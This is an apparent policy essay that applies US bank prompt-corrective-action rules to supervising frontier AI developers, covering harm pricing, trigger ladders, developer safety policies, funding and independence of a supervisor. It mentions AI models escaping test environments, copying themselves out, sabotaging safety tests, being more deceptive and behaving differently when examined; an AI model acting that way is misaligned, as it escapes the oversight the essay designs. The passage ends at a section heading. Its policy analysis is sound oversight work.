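A permanent loss of human control over AI would be hard to price even if nobody died. Suppose it cost people a tenth of world output, or about $12 trillion, every year forever. The value of that loss today depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a loss for each year of delay. It is $400 trillion at a rate of 3% and $1,200 trillion at 1%, and the choice of rate is partly an ethical judgement about how much the future matters. These figures also leave out the loss of control itself, which most people would object to even if AI made them richer.

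Money is an even worse measure of the harm from concentrated power. If a small group used AI to take over a country and kept the economy running well, an accountant might find no loss. Asking what people would pay to prevent the takeover doesn't help much, because the group may be able to outbid everyone else.

Damage to courts, elections and the press usually builds up slowly and has many causes. An official could add up the cost of rerunning an election that AI-generated fakes had disrupted, but the total would not include the lasting harm if half the voters no longer believed any result. A capital rule would count only the harm that can be priced, so a developer could lower its capital requirement by shifting its risks toward harm that cannot be priced.

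### What crude numbers can do

Murray and colleagues defend publishing uncertain numbers because experts can then find exactly where they disagree. In their ransomware study, experts disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about an attack's chance of success, so better data on the number of gangs would help more than more discussion of hacking skill. Critics have nothing so specific to challenge when a developer only calls its risk "acceptable". Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that imagining a catastrophe in enough detail to estimate its cost leads people to think of ways to prevent it, even if the estimate is poor.

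Officials may forget how poor an estimate of AI harm was when they use it to set capital requirements, which involves comparing different kinds of risk and allocating resources. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a single score hides uncertainty and can give a false sense of precision, particularly when officials use it for either purpose.

A money estimate can reasonably guide a decision if the decision would be the same across the estimate's whole plausible range. Anterola and colleagues compare the added cyber harm with a benchmark of $1 billion a year, loosely based on SB 53. The added harm from open public access exceeds that benchmark even at the bottom of their range, so the case for restricting access does not depend on the exact figure. The added harm from vetted customers' access is below $1 billion on their central estimate but above it near the top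 of the range, so the estimate is too imprecise to settle whether to restrict that access. It would be even less useful for choosing between a $6 billion reserve and a $136 billion one.

### Limits without a price

A regulator can avoid putting a price on deaths by limiting how often deadly catastrophes may occur, as nuclear regulators do with reactor accidents. Suppose it allowed the whole industry one catastrophe every 10,000 years that kills more than a million people. If ten developers shared that limit equally, each would be allowed one every 100,000 years.

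No developer could show from experience that it met such a limit. It would have to calculate the risk from smaller parts, as nuclear engineers do with the failure rates of pumps and valves. Murray and colleagues break cyberattacks into steps in much the same way, but small errors in the estimates multiply. If an attack has ten steps and each estimate is 10% too high, the estimated chance of success is 2.6 times the true chance. The estimates are also harder to test than those for a pump, which engineers can run thousands of times, because attackers change their methods.

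Anterola and colleagues propose a limit that doesn't require putting a price on harm or estimating its frequency. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. Because results vary by chance, the rule would apply only if the model succeeded often enough to show that its true success rate was above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate from 3% to 56%. That whole range is above zero, so OpenAI would have to add the safeguards.

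For AI that automates AI research, which could worsen both loss of control and the concentration of power, they would measure how fast AI was progressing instead of estimating harm, and trigger safeguards when a model broke sharply from the earlier trend. A regulator could use limits like these to decide when a developer must tighten its safeguards, but not to work out how much money the developer should set aside.

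## Whether intervention should follow fixed triggers

The law could require officials to act once a model passes a test like the 32-step attack, or it could let them decide what the result means. US bank regulators had that discretion until 1991, when Congress decided they had used it badly and passed the prompt corrective action law.

### Why Congress limited regulators' choice

In the 1980s hundreds of savings institutions, which took deposits and mostly made home loans, ran out of capital. Regulators left many open for years. Closing one would have made its losses public, and waiting left some hope that property prices would recover. But owners who had lost their stake had a reason to gamble with their depositors' money, since they would keep any winnings and the deposit insurance fund would cover any losses.

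Bank regulators were also slow. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report from Congress's audit office, examined 72 banks struggling to meet their capital requirements. In about half of these cases, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. Regulators had a wide choice of penalties but preferred to work informally with banks. The accompanying testimony, also titled *Bank Supervision*, counted 37 cases that called for stronger action. Banks improved more often when regulators used their strongest measures, though this may be partly because regulators chose those measures for banks they thought could recover. GAO recommended a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act.

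### The five capital categories

The law sorts banks into five categories. eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, from the online edition of federal regulations, gives the current thresholds for national banks:

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
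| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

The first three ratios are percentages of risk-weighted assets. Common equity is mainly the ordinary shareholders' stake, tier 1 adds some preferred shares, and total capital also counts some long-term debt. Tangible equity leaves out most assets that a failed bank could not sell, such as its reputation. To be in either of the top two categories, a bank must pass every test for that category. The largest banks must also pass a second leverage test, set at 3%.

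The small bank in the opening example had capital of 12, risk-weighted assets of 150 and total assets of 250, so it was only just adequately capitalised. Any loss on its business loans would make it undercapitalised. A loss of more than 3.2 would make it significantly undercapitalised, and a loss of about 7.1 would put it in the lowest category with almost 5 of capital left, so regulators could close it before its depositors lost anything.

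### What becomes compulsory

The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* sets out what must happen in each category. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. The other restrictions build up as capital falls:

- **Undercapitalised.** The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and its regulator generally has 60 days to respond. The bank cannot grow, buy another company, open a branch or enter a new business unless it has an accepted plan that allows for this. Any parent company must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets.
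- **Significantly undercapitalised.** The regulator must also take at least one action from a list that includes making the bank sell shares, merge, shrink, stop a risky activity or replace its managers. Senior executives cannot get a bonus or a raise without the regulator's approval.
- **Critically undercapitalised.** The bank needs the FDIC's permission for any major unusual transaction, and after 60 days it generally has to stop paying certain creditors. Within 90 days, the regulator must hand the bank to a receiver, who winds it up, or to a conservator, who runs it.

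The regulator can depart from the 90-day rule if the FDIC agrees and the regulator records why a different action would work better, but the decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank's capital is still critically low on average in the quarter that starts 270 days after it entered the category, a receiver must take over. The bank can avoid this only if it has assets worth more than its debts, is following its plan, is profitable or has steadily improving earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also both certify that they do not expect it to fail.

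Regulators therefore keep some discretion, but the law gives them more room to be strict than to be lenient. They can treat a bank as one category lower because of unsafe practices, unless that would put it in the lowest category. They cannot move a bank up on the grounds that they trust its managers.

### How well it worked

The 2008 crisis was the law's first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without entering those categories. Losses as a share of assets were about the same at banks that had gone through the process and banks that had not.

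These figures leave out banks that raised capital to avoid the lower categories, and regulators told GAO that the law encourages banks to do this. They still show that the law often triggered action too late. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. A bank's capital falls only once it records its losses, and problems with its loans, earnings or management usually appear earlier.

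Regulators' discretion did no better. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average, but regulators often took no enforcement action or waited until the final days before failure. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the Fed's internal watchdog, reviewed the crisis and found that regulators had applied the law appropriately, but that the sudden downturn and the law's reliance on capital had limited its effect.

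GAO tested other warning signs, such as bad loans and a shortage of cash, and found they helped predict failure. It recommended that regulators consider adding triggers of this kind. Regulators have since raised the tier 1 thresholds and added the common equity test, but every trigger is still a measure of capital.

Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements until it failed in March 2023. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, but the rules let it leave most of those losses out of its capital ratios, so the ratios never fell far enough to trigger the compulsory steps. After it announced a loss on some of the bonds, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's review in April 2023 found that its examiners had 31 unresolved criticisms of the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks, but had not forced it to fix the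 problems.

### A ladder for AI developers

An AI version could keep the rising steps and use several different triggers, so that a danger missed by one might set off another. Mehta suggests combining measures of recent performance, which set the normal level of control, with forward-looking triggers that tighten it immediately. With illustrative numbers, the ladder might look like this:

| Rung | Trigger | Compulsory response | Way back down |
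|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repair | The model's robustness score averages below 0.75 over 90 days, or a required test is overdue | The developer submits a repair plan within 15 days and adds no users or tools | The average stays above 0.75 for the next 90 days, with no tests overdue |
| 2. Restrict | The model passes a set test of dangerous ability, or an agent escapes a test environment | Within 24 hours, the developer cuts the model off from the internet and from live products | Outside testers cannot get past the new safeguards |
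| 3. Freeze | Outside testers defeat the safeguards, or the model stays on rung 2 for 30 days | The developer uses the model only for isolated testing and does not train a larger one | Two outside teams, working separately, find that the safeguards hold |
| 4. Shut down | The model copies itself outside the company or sabotages a safety test | The developer stops running it, and the supervisor retires it after 30 days unless it publishes reasons not to | The supervisor and a second agency certify that a repaired version can return to rung 3 |

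The first rung uses an average because one bad result may be a fluke, but an average changes slowly. Suppose a developer replaces a model that scores 0.90 with a version that scores 0.50. The 90-day average would take 34 days to fall below 0.75. A second-rung test of dangerous ability could catch a serious problem on the first day.

A 24-hour deadline helps only if somebody notices the problem. After the July escape at OpenAI, the 24 hours would have started almost two weeks late. The ladder would therefore need continuous monitoring as well as tests.

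A bank can leave the lower categories by selling new shares. Raising money would not remove an AI model's ability to explain how to make a biological weapon, so easing restrictions on the developer has to depend on better safeguards. Outside testers would also need to use new tests for each assessment.

The bank law also requires an inspector general to investigate the regulator as well as the bank, generally within six months, if a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million. An AI law could require the same after any shutdown on the fourth rung.

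### Developers' own ladders

Several developers' safety frameworks already use fixed triggers, but no outside body enforces them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, which set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic would pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if its capabilities were well below the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were ready.

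Anthropic gave up the general promise to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company would now delay a highly capable model only if it had a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures and it needed to catch up with them.

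Anthropic (2026) said it also made the change because the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time a longer laboratory trial ended.

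The argument about competitors is a reason to have an outside enforcer, since a law could make every company pause together. Ambiguous test results are a more serious problem for compulsory triggers, because a government would use the same tests. Anthropic dealt with the ambiguity by adding the safeguards whenever it was unsure. That works if the safeguards are affordable, but few companies would accept a long pause on such unclear evidence.

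The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, answers that the company could always revise the policy and had warned it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. Both can be right, because a company that can revise its own promise has not bound itself the way the bank law binds a regulator.

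### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Anthropic also changed the definition of one of its most important thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. In February, a model would have met it if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets two alternative conditions. Either models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

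Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in the same time for the rate to double.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that, according to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction. Five days earlier, AP (2026) had reported an outside estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before.

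Acting on a forecast avoids the delay that weakened the bank law. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the comparison and decided when it had met the threshold. Crossing it does not require a pause. If Anthropic removes so much from the public version of a risk report on such models that readers cannot judge its conclusions, it must get an outside review of the report. It also plans stronger security and complete records of its AI development. It would have to delay its models only in the two situations involving competitors. With OpenAI and Google so close, Anthropic would struggle to show that it had a clear lead.

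### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI is a better example of a company stopping itself. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

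This shows that a developer can hold back an expensive product without a legal order. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do so if the cost were much higher, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the model failed a fixed requirement or managers made a judgement that could have been different under more pressure.

### A shared limit and the problem of measuring it

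On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Such an agreement would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, provided the other developers kept to it.

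The limits need a yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

> Perplexity = 1 ÷ the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next

Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it takes little computation and gives a single number. If a model gave the next three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the geometric mean would be 0.25 and the perplexity, its reciprocal, would be 4. A better model would have a lower perplexity.

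Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with a perplexity of 4 could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

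Kaplan's objection is persuasive, and Silicon Valley Bank had the same problem with its capital ratio. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several triggers, but a limit based on it alone would let developers increase the danger in other ways.

### False alarms

Officials with discretion can wait too long or go easy on a company they favour, and fixed triggers make both harder. But a fixed trigger also requires a response when nothing is wrong. Suppose a supervisor tests 20 models every month, or 240 tests a year. Four of the tests involve a real danger, which the test detects 90% of the time. It also gives a false alarm in 5% of the others:

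| Rule | Real dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one positive test | 3.6 a year | 11.8 a year |
| Act only if a second, independent test agrees | 3.2 a year | 0.6 a year |

Under the first rule, about three quarters of the alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if each one led to a few days of restricted access, but not if it shut down a model that hospitals used. The ladder above allows for this by restricting a model after one result and freezing it only after further evidence.

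### Concealment and races

Strict responses also give developers a reason to hide problems. Suppose a model earns $50 million a day, and reporting an escape would lead to a 20-day freeze, which would cost $1 billion. If a developer that stayed silent had a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be at least $9 billion, on top of the freeze, to make reporting the cheaper choice. If the first response cost only three days of revenue, a penalty of $1.35 billion would be enough.

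A developer could avoid some triggers by not running the tests. Congress anticipated a similar problem with banks, so an undercapitalised bank that does not submit an acceptable plan on time gets the same treatment as a significantly undercapitalised one. On the AI ladder, a developer that missed a deadline for a test of dangerous ability could move up a rung, as if the test had found that ability in its model.

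Mehta worries that developers might also race to pass a threshold before stricter requirements apply. For example, if a new limit exempted models already on sale, a developer would have a reason to release its next model early and finish testing it later. Applying the limit to existing models would remove that reason. Mehta would also use gradual steps and let developers help set the thresholds, so that they see the rules as legitimate. Letting developers help is riskier than using gradual steps, because they would have an interest in setting the thresholds too high.

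An AI law could follow the bank law in giving the supervisor more freedom to be strict than to be lenient. The supervisor could act before a model reached a trigger if its examiners saw a danger that the tests had missed. To do less than the ladder required, it would have to publish its reasons, and the exception would expire after 30 days unless the supervisor justified it again.

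## Who pays for the supervisor and who controls it

A supervisor that can freeze a model earning $50 million a day will come under pressure from the developer, which will want leniency, and from politicians, who may want leniency for one company and harshness for another. Its ability to resist depends largely on who pays for it and who can fire its leaders.

### How financial regulators get their money

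The Fed funds itself mainly with interest from the government bonds it owns. The OCC charges national banks fees based mostly on their size, and the FDIC charges banks premiums for deposit insurance. The SEC collects fees on securities trades but can spend only what Congress approves each year. FINRA relies on fees from its members. Its board approves its yearly budget (FINRA, *Board of Governors December Meeting*, 2025) and decides how to use the previous year's fines (FINRA, 2026).

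| Body | Main source of money | What this protects against | What it exposes the body to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Interest on its bonds | Budget cuts by Congress, pressure from banks that pay | Weak outside control of its spending |
| OCC | Fees from national banks | Budget cuts by Congress | Lost income if banks switch to another regulator |
| FDIC | Insurance premiums | Budget cuts by Congress | A need for higher premiums just when banks are weakest |
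| SEC | Yearly appropriation | Dependence on the firms it regulates | Budget cuts and government shutdowns |
| FINRA | Members' fees | Budget cuts and government shutdowns | Pressure from the members who pay |

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings institutions until 2011, shows how relying on fees can weaken supervision. Washington Mutual supplied 12–15% of the office's revenue, according to a Senate investigation, and the office treated the bank leniently until the bank collapsed in 2008. If ten AI developers shared a supervisor's costs equally, each would supply 10%. But a developer that had to keep paying the same supervisor would have less leverage than Washington Mutual, which could have taken its fees to another regulator.

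Yearly appropriations avoid that problem, but a government shutdown can then interrupt the supervisor's work. During the shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the SEC sent most of its staff home for six weeks. An AI supervisor in the same position could lose most of its examiners for longer than some developers take to test a new model.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* left of independence

Secure funding does little good if the president can replace a regulator's leaders for making an unwelcome decision. Congress used to prevent this at many agencies by allowing removal only for causes such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any such cause. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

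In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the firings and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed for-cause removal protections. The court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president and be removable at will. It found that the FTC exercised executive power by writing binding rules, by investigating companies and judging violations itself, and by suing for penalties. An AI supervisor of the kind Wills proposes would need at least some of these powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes similar provisions at dozens of other agencies as being on "precarious legal footing".

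The court noted that not every office carries executive power, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform that only help Congress legislate. A body that only tested models and reported to Congress might therefore be allowed leaders protected from removal by the president, but the court did not decide this. Congress may have to choose between an independent evaluator that cannot block a release, much like the one OpenAI proposes, and a supervisor that can block one but answers to the president.

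The court also left open whether the Fed was different, then decided the question in a second case the same day. President Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged mortgage fraud before she took office. In *Trump v. Cook*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) upheld the Fed's removal protections by 5–4 and let Cook stay in office while she fought her case. It relied on the history of the country's first two national banks, which early Congresses had shielded from presidential control so that politicians could not manipulate the money supply. This is the only exception to the *Slaughter* rule so far, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

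Congress probably could not use the exception by making the Fed supervise AI. In a footnote in *Cook*, the court says it is not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The law firm Jones Day (2026) reads this as a prohibition, though the court only declined to approve the idea. Even the Fed's supervision of banks may be vulnerable. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in dissent whether all the Fed's existing regulatory powers have the necessary connection to monetary policy, and Brookings lists this among the open questions.

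The court's main argument for presidential control is that voters then know whom to blame. This is an advantage after a visible failure, but it helps much less if the White House quietly tells a supervisor to go easy on one developer, because voters may never hear of it.

### Thomas's private board

Thomas accepts that any federal agency will now follow the president, and would instead give independence to the industry-run regulator that the agency supervises. The regulator would be a private non-profit whose board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years and could be removed only by the board. Independent members, with no significant business ties to developers, would outnumber industry members by two or three. Developers would jointly elect the industry members, because giving every company its own seat would eventually make the board too large to work.

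Making the AI board private may not be enough to protect it from presidential control. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down removal protections for members of the board that oversees company auditors, even though Congress had set it up as a private non-profit. The SEC appointed that board's members, whereas the supervising agency in Thomas's proposal could only veto candidates, which should make the AI board easier to defend.

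The agency would also approve the regulator's budget, so a hostile president could try to underfund it. Thomas would guard against this with a levy on companies that provide computing power. The law would set the levy's minimum and maximum as percentages of spending on compute. The providers would pass the cost on to their customers, including people who run foreign or open-weight models on American computers. No single developer could threaten to withhold its contribution.

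Thomas suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for engineers' pay. At that rate, 200 engineers, enough for permanent teams of 20 at ten developers, would cost $200 million before any other expenses. If providers sold $200 billion of compute a year, a levy of 0.1% would cover it. With legal limits of 0.05% and 0.2%, the agency could halve the budget but cut it no further. (Thomas does not propose specific percentages.)

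The levy's money is less separate from the developers than it seems, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also build models. The levy would also fail the test set by Council on Foreign Relations experts, that "no dollar generated by an AI company" may influence the definition of safety. A legal minimum reduces the danger, since a company that must pay cannot easily use its payment to bargain.

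Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same pay and funding as a self-regulatory organization (SRO). But Thomas argues that in practice Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million, while it has repeatedly created SROs that can pay what they like.

### FINRA asks for an industry majority

Thomas modeled the board's independent majority on FINRA's. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), its board has 22 to 25 members, with ten seats for industry, one for the chief executive and the rest for the public. On November 2, three months after Thomas's article, FINRA asked the SEC to allow an industry majority.

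Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) describes a proposal to shrink the board to between 13 and 20 members and give industry one or two more seats than the public. Excluding the chief executive, industry would outnumber the public seven to five on the smallest board and ten to nine on the largest. Industry could also have majorities on the nominations, finance and regulatory policy committees, but not on the audit committee. Members could serve for nine consecutive years instead of six.

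The public majority on FINRA's board goes back to the Nasdaq scandal of the 1990s. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had enforced some of its rules inadequately and that Nasdaq dealers had undue influence over it. The SEC's order required substantial public and non-industry representation. FINRA argues that the old conflict ended when its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, that professional staff now control enforcement decisions, and that the SEC still oversees it. It also expects a smaller board with more industry members to be more efficient and better informed.

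Those points are reasonable for stock trading, but an AI regulator would have no comparable way to end its conflict of interest, because it would be judging the products its members sell. The request also shows how a safeguard can weaken 30 years after the scandal that prompted it. FINRA needs only the SEC's approval to change its board, and after *Slaughter* the president can probably fire the SEC's leaders at will. If Congress wrote the requirement for an independent majority into the AI law, only Congress could remove it.

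A majority of seats would not guarantee independence either. The Council on Foreign Relations experts describe "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. Thomas's method of choosing members could encourage this. A new independent member would need the support of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independent ones, so that both sides respect the choice. On a board with 12 independent and ten industry members, five industry members could block a candidate whom the other 17 wanted. Developers could use that power to keep out their toughest critics. Requiring only the independent members' approval would be safer, even if industry respected the choice less.

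### Capture through money and through outlook

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it. An examiner who spends every day with a developer's staff may come to share their view of which risks are serious, especially if those staff are famous in the field. Both problems are worse under supervision than under fixed rules, because examiners have more discretion and keep much of their work confidential.

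Wills collects safeguards from bank supervision:

- moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years;
- doing more of the traditional on-site work elsewhere;
- making supervisors wait several years before joining a company they supervised;
- examining one subject across several companies at once;
- giving overlapping responsibilities to more than one agency;
- having peers or other organisations review the supervisors' work;
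- hiring people with different outlooks, and appointing a devil's advocate.

Reviews that compare the same practice across companies look the most useful for AI. An examiner at a developer that gives its agents wide internet access may come to think this is normal, and would learn that it isn't by checking nine other companies.

Some of the other safeguards have drawbacks. If a team of 20 replaces everyone every five years, it gets four new members a year. If each needs a year to understand the company, a fifth of the team is always still learning. Working off-site reduces socialising but loses the security of on-site inspection.

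The waiting period is harder to impose in AI because the pay gap is so large. Someone who would earn $200,000 as an examiner and could earn $1 million at a developer would give up $2.4 million over a three-year wait, and might turn down the examiner job for that reason. The salaries Thomas proposes would remove most of that gap. They would not stop supervisors from sharing the developers' outlook, and neither would Thomas's proposal to borrow staff from developers to draft rules.

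Mehta adds two measures that would help outsiders notice capture: publishing records of officials' private meetings with industry and giving other groups seats on the panels that write rules. Mehta also wants the regulator to employ enough machine-learning experts to check developers' claims itself.

### When the government is the danger

A government may still misuse a supervisor that resists the companies. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities, force companies to help intelligence services, demand backdoors into their models or punish a company that has fallen out of favour. A reporting system that developers join voluntarily under a friendly government could pass unchanged to a hostile one.

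A president who wanted a developer to drop its limits on military use of a model could have the supervisor delay the developer's next release for "further safety review". Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the delay was a threat or a response to a genuine concern. If the head of the agency refused, the president could appoint someone else.

Mehta proposes five safeguards:

- a law limiting what officials may do with reported data, with penalties for other uses;
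- reports that cover dangerous capabilities and security but leave out model files, users' data and trade secrets;
- an oversight board with seats for developers and civil society, and public reports on who has used the data;
- the right to challenge designations and emergency measures in court;
- an expiry date, so that the system ends unless the legislature renews it.

Mehta presents these safeguards as ways to reduce the risk and accepts that any central coordinator will pose some. The limit on using data is weak because the officials who would prosecute a breach also answer to the president. Letting developers sue would partly fix this. The second safeguard conflicts with the wide access that Wills wants. One compromise would let examiners look at sensitive material on the developer's premises but store only their conclusions.

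An expiry date could also help developers that want no supervision, because they would only have to persuade Congress to do nothing, which is usually easier than persuading it to pass a repeal. A long period, such as ten years, would give them fewer chances to let the system lapse while still requiring a later government to justify it.

### Where to put the supervisor

Thomas finds something wrong with every existing agency. The table adds the British and European bodies, with older figures for size where these give a sense of scale:

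| Body | Size | Powers over frontier developers | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Cannot compel reports or block a release | Already tests frontier models | Its parent department promotes industry |
| SEC | Over 4,000 staff and about $2.1 billion in 2025 | None designed for model safety | Long experience of supervising SROs | Lacks technical experts and facilities for secret tests |
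| Treasury | A large department with no model-testing body | None designed for model safety | Experience of financial crises | Little related technical expertise |
| New US agency | Up to Congress | Up to Congress | A fresh start | Hardest to pass, and could take years to set up |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £100 million to start its predecessor in 2023 | None in law, so it depends on developers' cooperation | Strong record of testing models | Cannot insist on access |
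| EU AI Office | About 125 staff in 2025 | Can evaluate models, with fines and market restrictions available to the Commission | Binding powers | Also has the job of promoting AI |

At Thomas's benchmark salary, $10 million would pay for ten engineers. The European AI Office has the strongest powers and the British institute is better known for its technical work, so neither is a complete model for a supervisor. Neither is independent of politics, because the AI Office is part of the European Commission and the British institute belongs to a government department.

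Thomas would build the American supervisor from CAISI, moving its model testing and its coordination with other agencies into a new body within the Commerce Department. CAISI's work on standards, foreign models and international cooperation would stay at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which doesn't regulate anyone. Mehta would instead start with a voluntary pilot in which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, receives the safety reports and CAISI does the technical work. The bureau is responsible for the controls that shut off Anthropic's models in June, which makes Mehta's limits on using the data more important.

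The SEC looks like the weakest choice, even though the plan Bessent helped develop includes it. It knows how to supervise a private regulator, but it would have to judge whether a rule about biological or cyber risks was good enough, and people who can do that are harder to hire than lawyers with SRO experience.

### How wide the mandate should be

A supervisor with one job can hire people suited to that job and explain its decisions in terms of it. Wills worries that lawmakers would keep adding subjects such as privacy and discrimination, which are less suited to this kind of supervision, until the supervisor lost sight of its original purpose. The FTC, for comparison, now enforces about 80 laws.

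The Council on Foreign Relations experts argue that the public would not trust a narrow supervisor that measured what companies and security agencies fear while nobody examined jobs, privacy and inequality. A supervisor without public support would be easier for a president or the industry to weaken. The best answer is probably to give other agencies real powers over those subjects at the same time, because a team trained to catch a model sabotaging its successor has no special skill in judging whether a hiring tool is fair.

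Promoting the industry is a worse duty to add to a supervisor's role, because it can conflict directly with safety. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in a 1974 law that created the NRC. CAISI has moved in the opposite direction. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and Mehta notes that the government redirected it towards standards and innovation in 2025.

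Thomas thinks the choice of department matters less now, because any agency's attitude will follow the party in power. That is true of the agency's leaders, but a law can still make preventing severe harm the agency's only duty. A court can then overturn a decision that the agency justified on the grounds of industry growth.

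## Whether a supervisor can keep up with the technology

A supervisor with secure funding and a clear duty could still fall behind the companies it oversees. Frontier models may change faster than officials can examine them. Officials may also lack the skill to judge what they find, and the models may behave differently during an examination than in ordinary use. More frequent examinations would help officials keep up with changes, but would not make the examiners more expert or the tests more reliable.

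### How far models move between examinations

If a measured ability of frontier models doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in the year between two examinations. If progress becomes twice as fast, the ability doubles every two months and grows 64-fold over the same period.

| Time between examinations | Growth if it doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
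| 18 months | 23-fold | 512-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |

US regulators examine small banks every 12 to 18 months. If an AI examiner on that schedule found a model that could finish two-hour tasks, a year later the developer might have one that could finish 16-hour tasks, or at the faster pace, 128-hour tasks, which is more than three working weeks. An examiner who was willing to let the two-hour model run unattended might not allow the 16-hour model to, though a model that can finish tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

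Four months is a realistic figure. METR, the non-profit that investigated the escape at OpenAI, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first found this length doubling every seven months, but that it doubled about every 3.5 months among more recent models, released up to 2025. The faster rate is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

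### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

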